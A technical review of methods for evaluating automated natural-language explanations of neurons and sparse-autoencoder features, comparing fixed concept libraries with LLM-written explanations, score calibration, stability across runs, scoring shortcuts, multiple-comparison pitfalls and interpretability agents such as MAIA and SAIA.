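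The systems Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variance. But a description can help rebuild the state even if it is false. An explanation for a text about a dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the text never mentions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that with the standard training method, explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

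Copying the original text can also raise an explanation's score. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried a version that received the states at 12 consecutive tokens and had to convey the last one. Its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The 12-token version recovered about 80% of the variance, but a model given only the last 12 tokens of text, with no explanation, recovered 64%, so much of the information in that state was available from the wording of the text. The copying did not seem to make the explanations worse on the study's other tests.

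### What free explanations still miss

An explainer with no list of permitted answers can still, in practice, describe only patterns that its examples contain. OpenAI's five excerpts held 320 tokens out of 3.84 million, or one in 12,000. Paulo and colleagues' 40 examples covered about one token in 7,800. If one meaning of a polysemantic neuron produces its strongest activations and another produces weaker ones, the five strongest excerpts would show only the first meaning.

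Short examples also hide patterns that depend on distant text. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token examples to work badly for features that are active over longer passages. For example, a feature that responds to a character's second appearance in a story would look like one that responds to names.

Rare features may provide no examples. In the larger Gemma SAE, with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of features never activated in the 10 million tokens of web text, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With text closer to the model's training data, only 1% never activated. A feature that looks dead may therefore activate on different text.

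An explainer's output may state that it found no useful pattern. For one neuron in the smallest GPT-2 model, the explanation on Neuronpedia is that there was not enough information to determine the neuron's behaviour. This is more helpful than an invented pattern, but explainers don't always produce such an answer. For example, the vague explanation of the leftover-food feature described a pattern in articles and prepositions, which appear in almost any English text.

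Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer to write a concise description and not to list possible interpretations. This prevents rambling when a feature has one meaning. But a polysemantic neuron has several, so a list might be the correct answer, and the explainer has to either choose one meaning or find a phrase broad enough for all of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead breaks a neuron's behaviour into separate parts, explains them and revises the explanations using the neuron's activations. On three open models, its explanations predicted activations better than explanations written in one pass.

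Familiar phrases can also make different features look alike. Neuronpedia's explanations described one feature in Llama 3.1 8B as technical terms for web development and design, and another as technical terms for databases and software development. SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements, especially those for page layout, and the second as code that sets up and fills databases. He et al. measured how often features with very different directions received very similar explanations. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default explanations, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. Much of the vagueness therefore comes from the explainer rather than the features.

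It is harder to tell when the explainer lacks a word for what the network uses. The explainer would probably use the nearest familiar category, or several at once. Paulo and colleagues print explanations of some randomly chosen features. One, for a feature in the first layer of Gemma, begins with nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts" and goes on to names, organisations, resources and "varied applications". It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. The feature might respond to something English has no word for, to several unrelated things, or to something simple that the explainer missed. The scores don't distinguish these cases, and neither does a low best score from a fixed library.

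Tests with known answers can't settle this either. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, who built artificial components that respond to texts close in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". When shown the word sequences that most activated each component, a language model recovered 88% of the phrases. It recovered about 67% when the components were noisier or the collection of texts was narrower. But these components all had short English descriptions because the researchers built them from one, whereas a component that a network learns may not have one.

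Feldhus and Kopf note that explanations depend heavily on the prompt and the explainer model. Repeating the request with several prompts, explainers and text samples would show which parts of an explanation are stable, but it would not reveal a concept that every explainer overlooks.

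## Comparing scores and deciding whether to trust them

Fixed libraries are usually scored by variance explained or intersection over union (IoU), and open-ended explanations by simulation, detection or fuzzing. Comparing the two approaches requires putting these scores on one scale. The arithmetic is easy for variance explained and simulation scores, but the choice of test data can change a score as much as the quality of the explanation does.

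### From variance explained to correlation

As mentioned earlier, the reduction in variance that Gurnee and colleagues used for yes-or-no properties is a squared correlation. To see why, let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be a neuron's average activation on tokens with and without the property, β the share of tokens with it, and σ² the total variance. The total variance is the average variance inside the two groups plus the part due to the gap between their means, which is β(1 − β)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)². The score is the share of the total that comes from the gap:

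score = β(1 − β)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)² / σ²

A correlation is the covariance of two lists divided by both standard deviations. The covariance of the label and the activation is β(1 − β)(*m*₁ − *m*₀), and the label's standard deviation is √(β(1 − β)). Therefore

*r* = √(β(1 − β)) · (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / σ

and squaring *r* gives the score. In the earlier numerical example, the exact label's score of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.90, and the score of 0.40 for the labels that were too broad or too narrow corresponds to about 0.63.

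Variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the same result looks more impressive when reported as a correlation. A correlation of 0.3, for example, corresponds to only 9% of the variance. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron that is unusually inactive when a property is present can score as well as one that is unusually active. Reports of variance explained should therefore include the sign of the correlation.

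### Why a simulation score can't simply be squared

OpenAI's threshold for a good explanation was a simulation score of 0.8. Calibration and sampling both prevent a valid comparison between that threshold and the scores of the exact and flawed labels, even though its square, 0.64, falls between them.

Calibration concerns the scale of the predictions. With a yes-or-no label, the variance formula in effect predicts the real average of each group, so the scale is already the best possible, but a simulator has to guess it. In the earlier example about the tight end, the correlation was 0.87 at any scale, which gives 0.75 when squared. The predictions as given explain 71% of the variance. If the simulator had halved every prediction, they would explain 56%, and if it had doubled them, they would do worse than predicting the average every time. A squared simulation score is therefore the variance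 the predictions explain after their scale is fitted to the real activations. OpenAI's procedure included such a calibration step, but Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that it cannot change the correlation as long as the fitted slope is positive.

Sampling matters more. Gurnee and colleagues computed their scores on ordinary text, while OpenAI's best-known scores come from top-and-random sampling. Suppose we give the neuron from the numerical example a similar test, where half the tokens are a fair sample of those with the property and half are random.

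| Label | Correlation on ordinary text | Correlation on the mixed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Twice as broad | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Half as broad | 0.63 | 0.54 |

On the mixed sample, the label that is twice as broad scores almost as well as the exact one. The irrelevant tokens it covers make up 2% of ordinary text but only 1% of the sample, while the relevant tokens make up about half of the sample. Squaring the broad label's correlation of 0.92 implies that it explains 84% of the variance, but on ordinary text it explains 40%. Converting one figure into the other requires information about how the label performs on ordinary text. To compare a library entry with a written explanation, researchers have to score both on the same tokens.

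### Two sanity tests for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues examined this kind of bias systematically by comparing 18 ways of scoring an activation vector against a concept vector. Two of them came up earlier under other names: recall is activation coverage, the share of a component's active inputs that the explanation covers, and precision is detection accuracy, the share of the covered inputs that activate the component. For the imaginary neuron that activates on pets, they give these results:

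| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

IoU gave only "pet" a perfect score, but recall doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Researchers measure only recall when they show raters a neuron's strongest images and ask whether the description fits. The human check of Network Dissection's labels was nearly the same, so it could not have revealed that a label was too broad.

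The sanity tests extend this example to any score. Both start from the correct explanation and damage it:

- **Missing labels.** Each 1 in the concept vector becomes 0 with a probability of one half, which makes the explanation too narrow.
- **Extra labels.** Random zeros become ones until the concept covers about twice as many inputs, which makes the explanation too broad.

A sound score should drop in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required it to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. They tested real neurons from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table shows some of the results for real neurons.

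| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score and AUPRC. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC summarises precision and recall across all activation thresholds. Variance explained was not on the list, but it is the square of the correlation, so it ranks positively correlated labels in the same order as correlation does.

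Most of the failures occurred with rare concepts. When a component was active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall could detect the extra labels. SAE features are active much less often. If a feature activates on one text in 10,000, and its explanation covers those texts and as many irrelevant ones, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive texts, falls only to 0.99995.

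This affects detection scores, because a detection test with equal numbers of activating and random texts effectively measures balanced accuracy. In the earlier "buff" example, the wider explanation scored higher and covered more of what activates the feature, but the test could hardly have shown that that explanation was too wide.

Tests that generate text from an explanation have the opposite bias. They don't show what activates the component besides text that fits the explanation, as with the earlier explanation about film titles containing "Hates". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore warn against relying on these tests alone.

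Their second experiment used neurons with a known role, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each represent one class. A good score should rank correct neuron-explanation pairs above incorrect ones. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0. Correlation with top-and-random sampling reached 0.66, slightly below recall. Passing the sanity tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed both, but it depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

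*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how much yes-or-no scoring loses by ignoring activation strength. OpenAI's simulation did predict strengths, but on a scale set by each neuron's maximum, so one extreme activation can squeeze all the others into the bottom of the scale. Zhang and Wang instead showed the scorer three texts, with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to put them in order. For 80 artificial features, they compared the correct explanation with one that swapped the triggers for strong and medium activation. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features on the ordering test, for 67 on the binned scale, and for at most 22 on yes-or-no tests.

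### High scores, high error rates

The bias towards broad explanations is part of why OpenAI's best-scoring explanations did badly on the retest mentioned earlier. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and picked 300 of them at random. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted GPT-4's explanation and put each in a sentence. The researchers checked whether the neuron activated on them. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those fitted the explanation.

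On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fitted its explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. A neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for colours, activated on "violet" but not on "magenta".

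Huang and colleagues explain how such errors can coexist with a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The strongest five all contain "2000", so the mistake shows only if one of the random five contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, the chance of that is about 0.5%. The explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although its precision is 0.5. Huang and colleagues' own test would reveal the error immediately, because about half of the generated examples would contain "2001".

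This explains the low precision but not the low recall. GPT-4 had been given only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. An explanation that was accurate for strong activations could therefore miss weak ones and have low recall. Among these 300 explanations, the F1 score was almost unrelated to the simulation score (a correlation of −0.1), though a weak relationship is less surprising when every simulation score is at least 0.8.

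The same group tested whether the explanations identified neurons that affect the model's answers. They used tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carried the year, the model should answer 2001. For each concept, they ran this test on groups of neurons chosen in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's explanations, or by how well each neuron's activations separated examples of the concept from other tokens.

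Neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks, and only those for numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen by their activations had much larger effects on every task. In the first layer, the best 20% accounted for 80% of the total effect. Choosing neurons by activation is close to using a fixed library with a single entry, since the researcher names the concept and ranks every neuron against it. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because it used activations on the test inputs. Still, searching GPT-4's descriptions worked far worse than measuring the concept directly for finding neurons that handle a known concept.

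Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as expected. Even a perfect description of one neuron might therefore have failed, so the result does not show that the explanations were wrong about inputs.

They also found many explanations too vague to test precisely. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". An entry in a fixed library can also be vague, but when a program assigns the labels, it applies the same rule to every case.

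### Fixed vocabularies and free captions on the same test

A fairer comparison of the two approaches would use the same simulator for both and randomly sampled data. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) ran such a test on vision models in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. Their simulator was SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that estimates the probability that a named concept appears in a picture. They scored each explanation by the correlation between those estimates and the neuron's activations on a random fifth of the data (10,000 images for ImageNet), with no extra sampling of strong activations.

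They avoided such sampling because strong activations account for little of what a neuron does. They set each neuron in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to zero and measured how much this changed its accuracy and error on each image. The captioning system MILAN uses only the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and these accounted for 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

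Their own method, linear explanation, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts from a fixed list:

predicted activation = *w*₁ · P(concept 1) + *w*₂ · P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the concept is in the picture, and the concepts and their weights come from a regression on separate training images. The concept list contained dataset labels and 6,800 English nouns. For one ResNet-50 neuron, the selected concepts included snow and dog-like animals. The neuron activated most strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on the animals. Methods that use only the most strongly activating images had missed the animals.

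| Method | Where the explanation comes from | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Free caption | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Network Dissection | One concept from a list | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect | One concept from a list, matched with CLIP | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Linear explanation | Weighted concepts from a list | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The three methods with fixed lists all did better than MILAN's free captions. But MILAN dates from 2022 and works from 15 images, so its result is weak evidence of what a current language model could write after seeing examples from the whole range of activations. Linear explanations also had an advantage because regression fits them to that whole range, and a written explanation could include several weighted concepts too. Oikarinen and Weng built the linear explanations with a smaller SigLIP model, which might have favoured those explanations, but the same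 pattern appeared with a simulator from another family.

Even the best correlation, 0.38, is modest and corresponds to about 14% of the variance. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced each ResNet-50 neuron's real activation with the simulated one and measured how much the classifier's errors changed. On a scale where 0 is no better than using the neuron's average and 1 is perfect, linear explanations scored 0.07 and the other methods at most 0.02. They think the scores are low mainly because many neurons have no simple explanation, although a better simulator or better explanations would also help.

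### How much scores change from one run to the next

A score is useful for comparisons only if repeating the test gives a similar result. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues checked this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026) for SAE features in a small model, Pythia-160M, and a larger one, Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used five random draws of example texts, four collections of text, two explainers, and three rewordings of each explanation.

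Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The ICC is 1 when each feature's score is identical on every run. It is about 0 when a feature's score on one run does not help predict its score on the next, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. Values under 0.5 are treated as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

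| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely changed when a language model reworded the explanation, but fuzzing scores were unreliable. Drawing new texts made all three scores unreliable. Similar explanations did not guarantee similar scores. For one Pythia feature, the five draws produced nearly identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

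A new draw also changed which features looked most interpretable. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as little as two random lists of ten would, or less. With 250 features, two random lists would share 0.4 features on average. This matters to anyone who picks high-scoring features for closer study.

Differences between SAE architectures were small by comparison. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three architectures and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% according to their main text and 50% according to their detailed results, and the architecture for less than 7% or 2%. The architecture's largest share was 11% or 15%, for detection on Apertus, still well below the text collection's share. Researchers who compare two SAEs on one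 draw from one collection therefore can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the SAEs.

Differences in scores between text collections need more careful interpretation. A feature for legal language may have a good explanation on contracts but no activations on computer code. Its score should then change, and we can learn something about the feature from the change. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text. The ten best features by simulation overlapped less than chance would predict, which is hard to attribute to specialised features.

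Some of the instability probably comes from short tests. Each detection score was based on about 20 texts, so one changed verdict could move it by about 0.05. The printed simulation prompt calls for one number per text instead of one per token, which would also leave few numbers for each correlation. The study used a single scorer and one layer of each model, so the exact percentages may not hold with other scorers or layers.

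Library scores don't vary with the explainer or the wording of its explanations, and Gurnee and colleagues computed theirs from far more text. But the scores still depend on which texts are collected, and a label can be wrong even when its score is stable.

A plain average over features can also hide worse explanations of the features that contribute most, because it gives a feature that hardly ever matters as much weight as one that is active everywhere. Zhang and Wang found that in a typical SAE with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active ones account for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of features that contributed most had slightly worse explanations. Scorers put the three texts for each of these features in exactly the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the other features and about 17% for guessing.

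### Scoring well without reading the explanation

Even a stable score may not measure the explanation. In October 2026, Chen showed that simple rules could score well on existing test data without using the explanation. Chen took 500 random SAE features from the smallest GPT-2 model. For these features, Neuronpedia had stored 1,001 runs of fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

Neuronpedia cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which fell on the middle token in 91.3% of cases, so the correct marks almost always included the middle token and the incorrect marks almost never did. Chen's rule, which answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

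Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. If the program had instead placed the incorrect marks at random, the rule would have scored 0.880. Incorrect examples had 3.6 marks on average and correct ones 1.9. A second rule, which only counted the marks and so didn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

The current version of EleutherAI's fuzzing program has other forms of the same weakness. It always marks the same position in its incorrect examples, and a rule that checks that position scored 0.978. The program also takes ten of its 50 test examples from those it showed to the explainer.

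OpenAI's simulation data has a different weakness, because its mix of strong and random passages makes the choice of passage informative. Chen splits the simulation score *r* into two parts:

*r* = *r*_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + *r*_b · η · η̂

- *r*_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average.
- *r*_b is the correlation between the real and predicted averages of the passages.
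- η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

The second part can be large even if the simulator cannot tell which word matters. A predictor that assigned every token its passage's true average would score exactly η. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages first, and a rule that predicted activity only throughout those five scored 0.227. Chen thought of that rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages, so the rule's score is no evidence that GPT-4 used the shortcut. But because the rule scored higher than GPT-4 without picking out any words, a score of 0.160 on this data is weak evidence that the simulator can pick out the right ones.

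Chen also found little sign that language models had exploited the shortcuts in the fuzzing data. Only 11 correct examples had no mark on the middle token, and the scorers still said "yes" to nine or ten of them. It remains unclear whether they responded to the number of marks. The rankings of features may also be sound. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers, as the simulator and scored 49 features on both Neuronpedia's passages and new ones without the position cue. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. With so few features, the test could easily have missed a partial change in the order.

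The danger is greater when researchers train a scorer on such data. A small network that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages had a simulation score of 0.526 on new features, and 0.438 when trained without explanations.

A shuffled-explanation control shows whether a scorer uses the explanation. The researcher gives each feature another feature's explanation and repeats the test. If the score stays high, it came from something other than the explanation. For this test, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random points, so that a scorer could not use position to predict where the activation would be strongest. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from differences within passages, so Jev was mainly predicting which words would activate the feature.

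Chen proposes drawing the incorrect marks in fuzzing from the same distribution as the correct ones. A rule that uses only the marks can have a balanced accuracy of at most (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), so no such rule can beat 0.5 when the distributions match. Chen has proved this bound but has not yet built the test.

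### What to report

A language model used as a scorer needs to be checked against people. *C²R* (2026), a study of SAE training, did this for GPT-5-mini and found 97.3% agreement with human verdicts but a correlation of only 0.74. Raw agreement can be high just because most of the answers are "no", so both figures are worth publishing. Scores from GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94.

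Small technical choices also belong in the description. When Chen recomputed Neuronpedia's activations without GPT-2's start-of-text marker, the typical correlation with the stored values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when Chen included the marker.

The checklist below extends one by van der Ben and colleagues, which covers the text, the sampling, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. A direct comparison of the two approaches also requires the same test text and the same score for both.

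| Item | Fixed library | Open-ended explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test text | Name, size and subject matter of the collection, and how common each property is in it | The same details, plus how many examples are strong or random and where the passages begin and end |
| Source of the hypothesis | The full list and the number of entries tried | Explainer, version, prompt and the examples it saw |
| Main score | Correlation with its sign, or IoU, on ordinary text | Correlation on ordinary text, beside any top-and-random, detection or fuzzing score |
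| Type of error | Precision and recall, with the activation threshold | Precision and recall, with the activation threshold |
| Labeller or scorer | Error rate of the people or software that assigned the labels | Scorer and version, with its agreement and correlation with human verdicts |
| Control | Score after pairing activations with labels from other texts | Score with shuffled explanations, and the best score from a rule that ignores them |
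| Stability | Results on a second, similar collection | The same, plus the ICC and the overlap of top features across several draws |
| Summary over components | Plain average, and an average weighted by each component's share of the activation | The same two averages |

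## Avoiding explanations that only confirm themselves

A correctly computed score can still mislead if the search for the explanation made a good score likely. Researchers using a fixed library may try many hypotheses and report the best one, while those using open-ended explanation may test an explanation on the same kind of examples that suggested it.

### The best of 500 chance matches

Suppose a library holds 500 properties, none of which has anything to do with a particular neuron, and a researcher scores them all on 50 independent examples. Small samples contain coincidences, so the average property will seem to explain 1/49, or about 2%, of the variance. The researcher keeps only the best property, though, and that one will do much better. A standard formula converts a score into a statistic, *t*, with a known distribution under pure chance:

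*t*² = *R*² · (*n* − 2) / (1 − *R*²)

- *R*² is the variance explained.
- *n* is the number of independent examples.

Testing 500 irrelevant properties on 50 examples will typically produce a best match that explains about 0.19 of the variance by chance. A score of 0.19 gives a *t* of about 3.4, which a single irrelevant property reaches about once in 650 tries, so the chance that at least one of the 500 reaches it is 1 − (1 − 1/650)⁵⁰⁰, or about 54%. Oikarinen and Weng's best explanations of ResNet-50 neurons explained only about 0.14 of the variance, but on 10,000 images, where chance matches are negligible.

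The last column of the table uses the 29 million pairs of neurons and properties from the GPT-2 example.

| Independent examples | Average irrelevant property | Best of 500 | Best of 29 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

These figures assume a roughly bell-shaped spread of activations. Chance matches can be a much worse problem for sparse features. If a feature is active on one example out of 50, and each of the 500 properties holds for one example chosen at random, about ten properties will match the feature perfectly. The figures also assume that the examples are independent. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, so 100,000 tokens from 50 documents may be little better than 50 examples for testing a topic label.

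The simplest remedy is to score the winning property on held-out data. On 50 new examples, its expected score drops from 0.19 to 0.02. This works only once, because a researcher who sees the low score and then tries the runner-up has made the new examples part of the search.

Repeating the search with shuffled labels, as in the coverage report described earlier, shows how high the best score gets when there is nothing to find. If the real best score beats at least 950 of 1,000 shuffled ones, chance alone would rarely produce it. Because the shuffled data keep the same sparse activations and overlapping properties, this method doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution.

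Researchers can also correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of properties. With 500 properties and 50 examples, this raises the passing score to about 0.27. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. It sorts the *m* results from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance. It finds the largest rank *k* whose *p*-value is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the tolerated share, and accepts all results up to that rank.

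A match can pass a corrected statistical test and still be uninteresting. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in its search for SAE features that respond to particular languages. For Arabic and Hebrew, 3,394 candidates passed the tests, but a language model judged only six of them specific and relevant. This may be partly because the program clusters prompts using the same activations that it then tests, and any clustering will produce groups that differ on some features.

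None of these remedies detects a correlation that holds across a whole collection of text, such as the one between the word "for" and loops in Python code.

### A neuron with three meanings

Open-ended explanations are especially exposed to this problem, because the explainer writes them to fit particular examples. The classic case comes from BERT, an early language model from Google. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence, not units in a feed-forward block. In each collection, they read the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of these three:

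| Collection | Sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events, with the date at the start of the sentence |
| Online novels | Someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

A researcher who used only the Quora questions would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles". More Quora questions would have supported that label, even if the researcher had kept them separate from the first batch.

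To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons also showed patterns 82% of the time, so a clear pattern wasn't evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit.

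Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's internal space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. Within a region, the sentences farthest in any given direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other even if the direction has no general meaning. In another region, the sentences farthest in the same direction are a different group of neighbours.

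Some directions had a more consistent meaning across texts. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7% in both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing every explanation on several collections. A single collection that mixes text from many sources is a partial substitute. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used one such collection, the Pile, and reports that the strongest examples for its neurons came from at least two sources. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Top-and-random sampling has the same weakness, since half of the test consists of the strongest examples.

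### Agents that test their own explanations

Another approach is to create examples that could prove an explanation wrong. OpenAI did this in one step by asking GPT-4 for counterexamples. An interpretability agent does it repeatedly. It is a language model that can run experiments on the network, read the results and choose what to try next.

MIT CSAIL built its agent, MAIA, on GPT-4V, a model that accepts images. MAIA writes short programs that retrieve the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, or edit existing ones. If the top images show dogs in bow ties, MAIA can generate a child in a bow tie, or replace the tie with a plain shirt, and measure the activation again. To limit confirmation bias, it can also prompt a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the active regions.

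The group tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons, each built to detect a known concept or combination of concepts. Human judges saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to the one from the captioning system MILAN in 73% of comparisons, and to a human expert's in 53%.

For real neurons, the group pooled test prompts based on the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the experts. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one description mentions only trains. Prompts written from that description alone would never include a dog. The pooled test could include a dog prompt based on a rival description, and the neuron could respond strongly where the trains-only description predicts low activation. Pooling exposes an omission only if at least one rival description mentions the missing concept.

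MIT CSAIL found that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images. The stopping rule is one weak point. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a MAIA-style agent to name visual concepts, instructs the agent to finish "when confident" and adds a further prompt to conclude after 25 rounds, but neither rule requires the explanation to pass a test.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) adds such a test. Its agent, SAIA, looks for visual details that affect how strongly a model recognises an object. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for two sets of images, one that should score high and one that should score low. If the model's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA analyses the failures and starts again, for up to ten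 rounds. In one case, SAIA had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears more readily in educational settings, but among the new images, the highest scores came from pictures of children interacting with the bear.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds less strongly when there is no beach. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, or the best of ten such agents. This measure closely resembles the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop, which gave SAIA some advantage. In a more independent check, GPT-4 compared the explanations with the planted dependency. For strong dependencies, it preferred SAIA's explanation to each alternative about 60% of the time.

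SAIA found both attributes in four cases out of five when a model needed them together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one case out of five when either attribute was enough. The MAIA-style agent never found both. Li and colleagues think SAIA stops too early when either attribute is enough, because an explanation that names one of them can already pass the test. SAIA also did worse on dependencies that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that favours men. Li and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model's expectations limited the hypotheses it considered.

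### Competing hypotheses

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent keeps several hypotheses about a feature and tries to separate them. Its procedure has five steps:

1. Start with one or more hypotheses, usually from the texts that most activate the feature.
2. For each hypothesis, write 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not.
3. Run the prompts through the model, score every hypothesis on seven metrics, and rank the hypotheses by their average position.
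4. Look at the weakest metrics and write new hypotheses that address them. Poor detection, for instance, suggests that the hypothesis is too broad.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the top hypothesis stops changing and new controls reveal no further errors.

If hypotheses with clearly different meanings end up with similar support, the agent marks the feature as polysemantic and reports them all.

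| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | Whether a language model can use the hypothesis to pick out the activating prompts |
| Fuzzing F1 | Whether the model accepts highlighted tokens as the cause of the activation |
| Surprisal AUROC | How much better the activating prompts fit the hypothesis than the controls do, on the model's 0–10 ratings |
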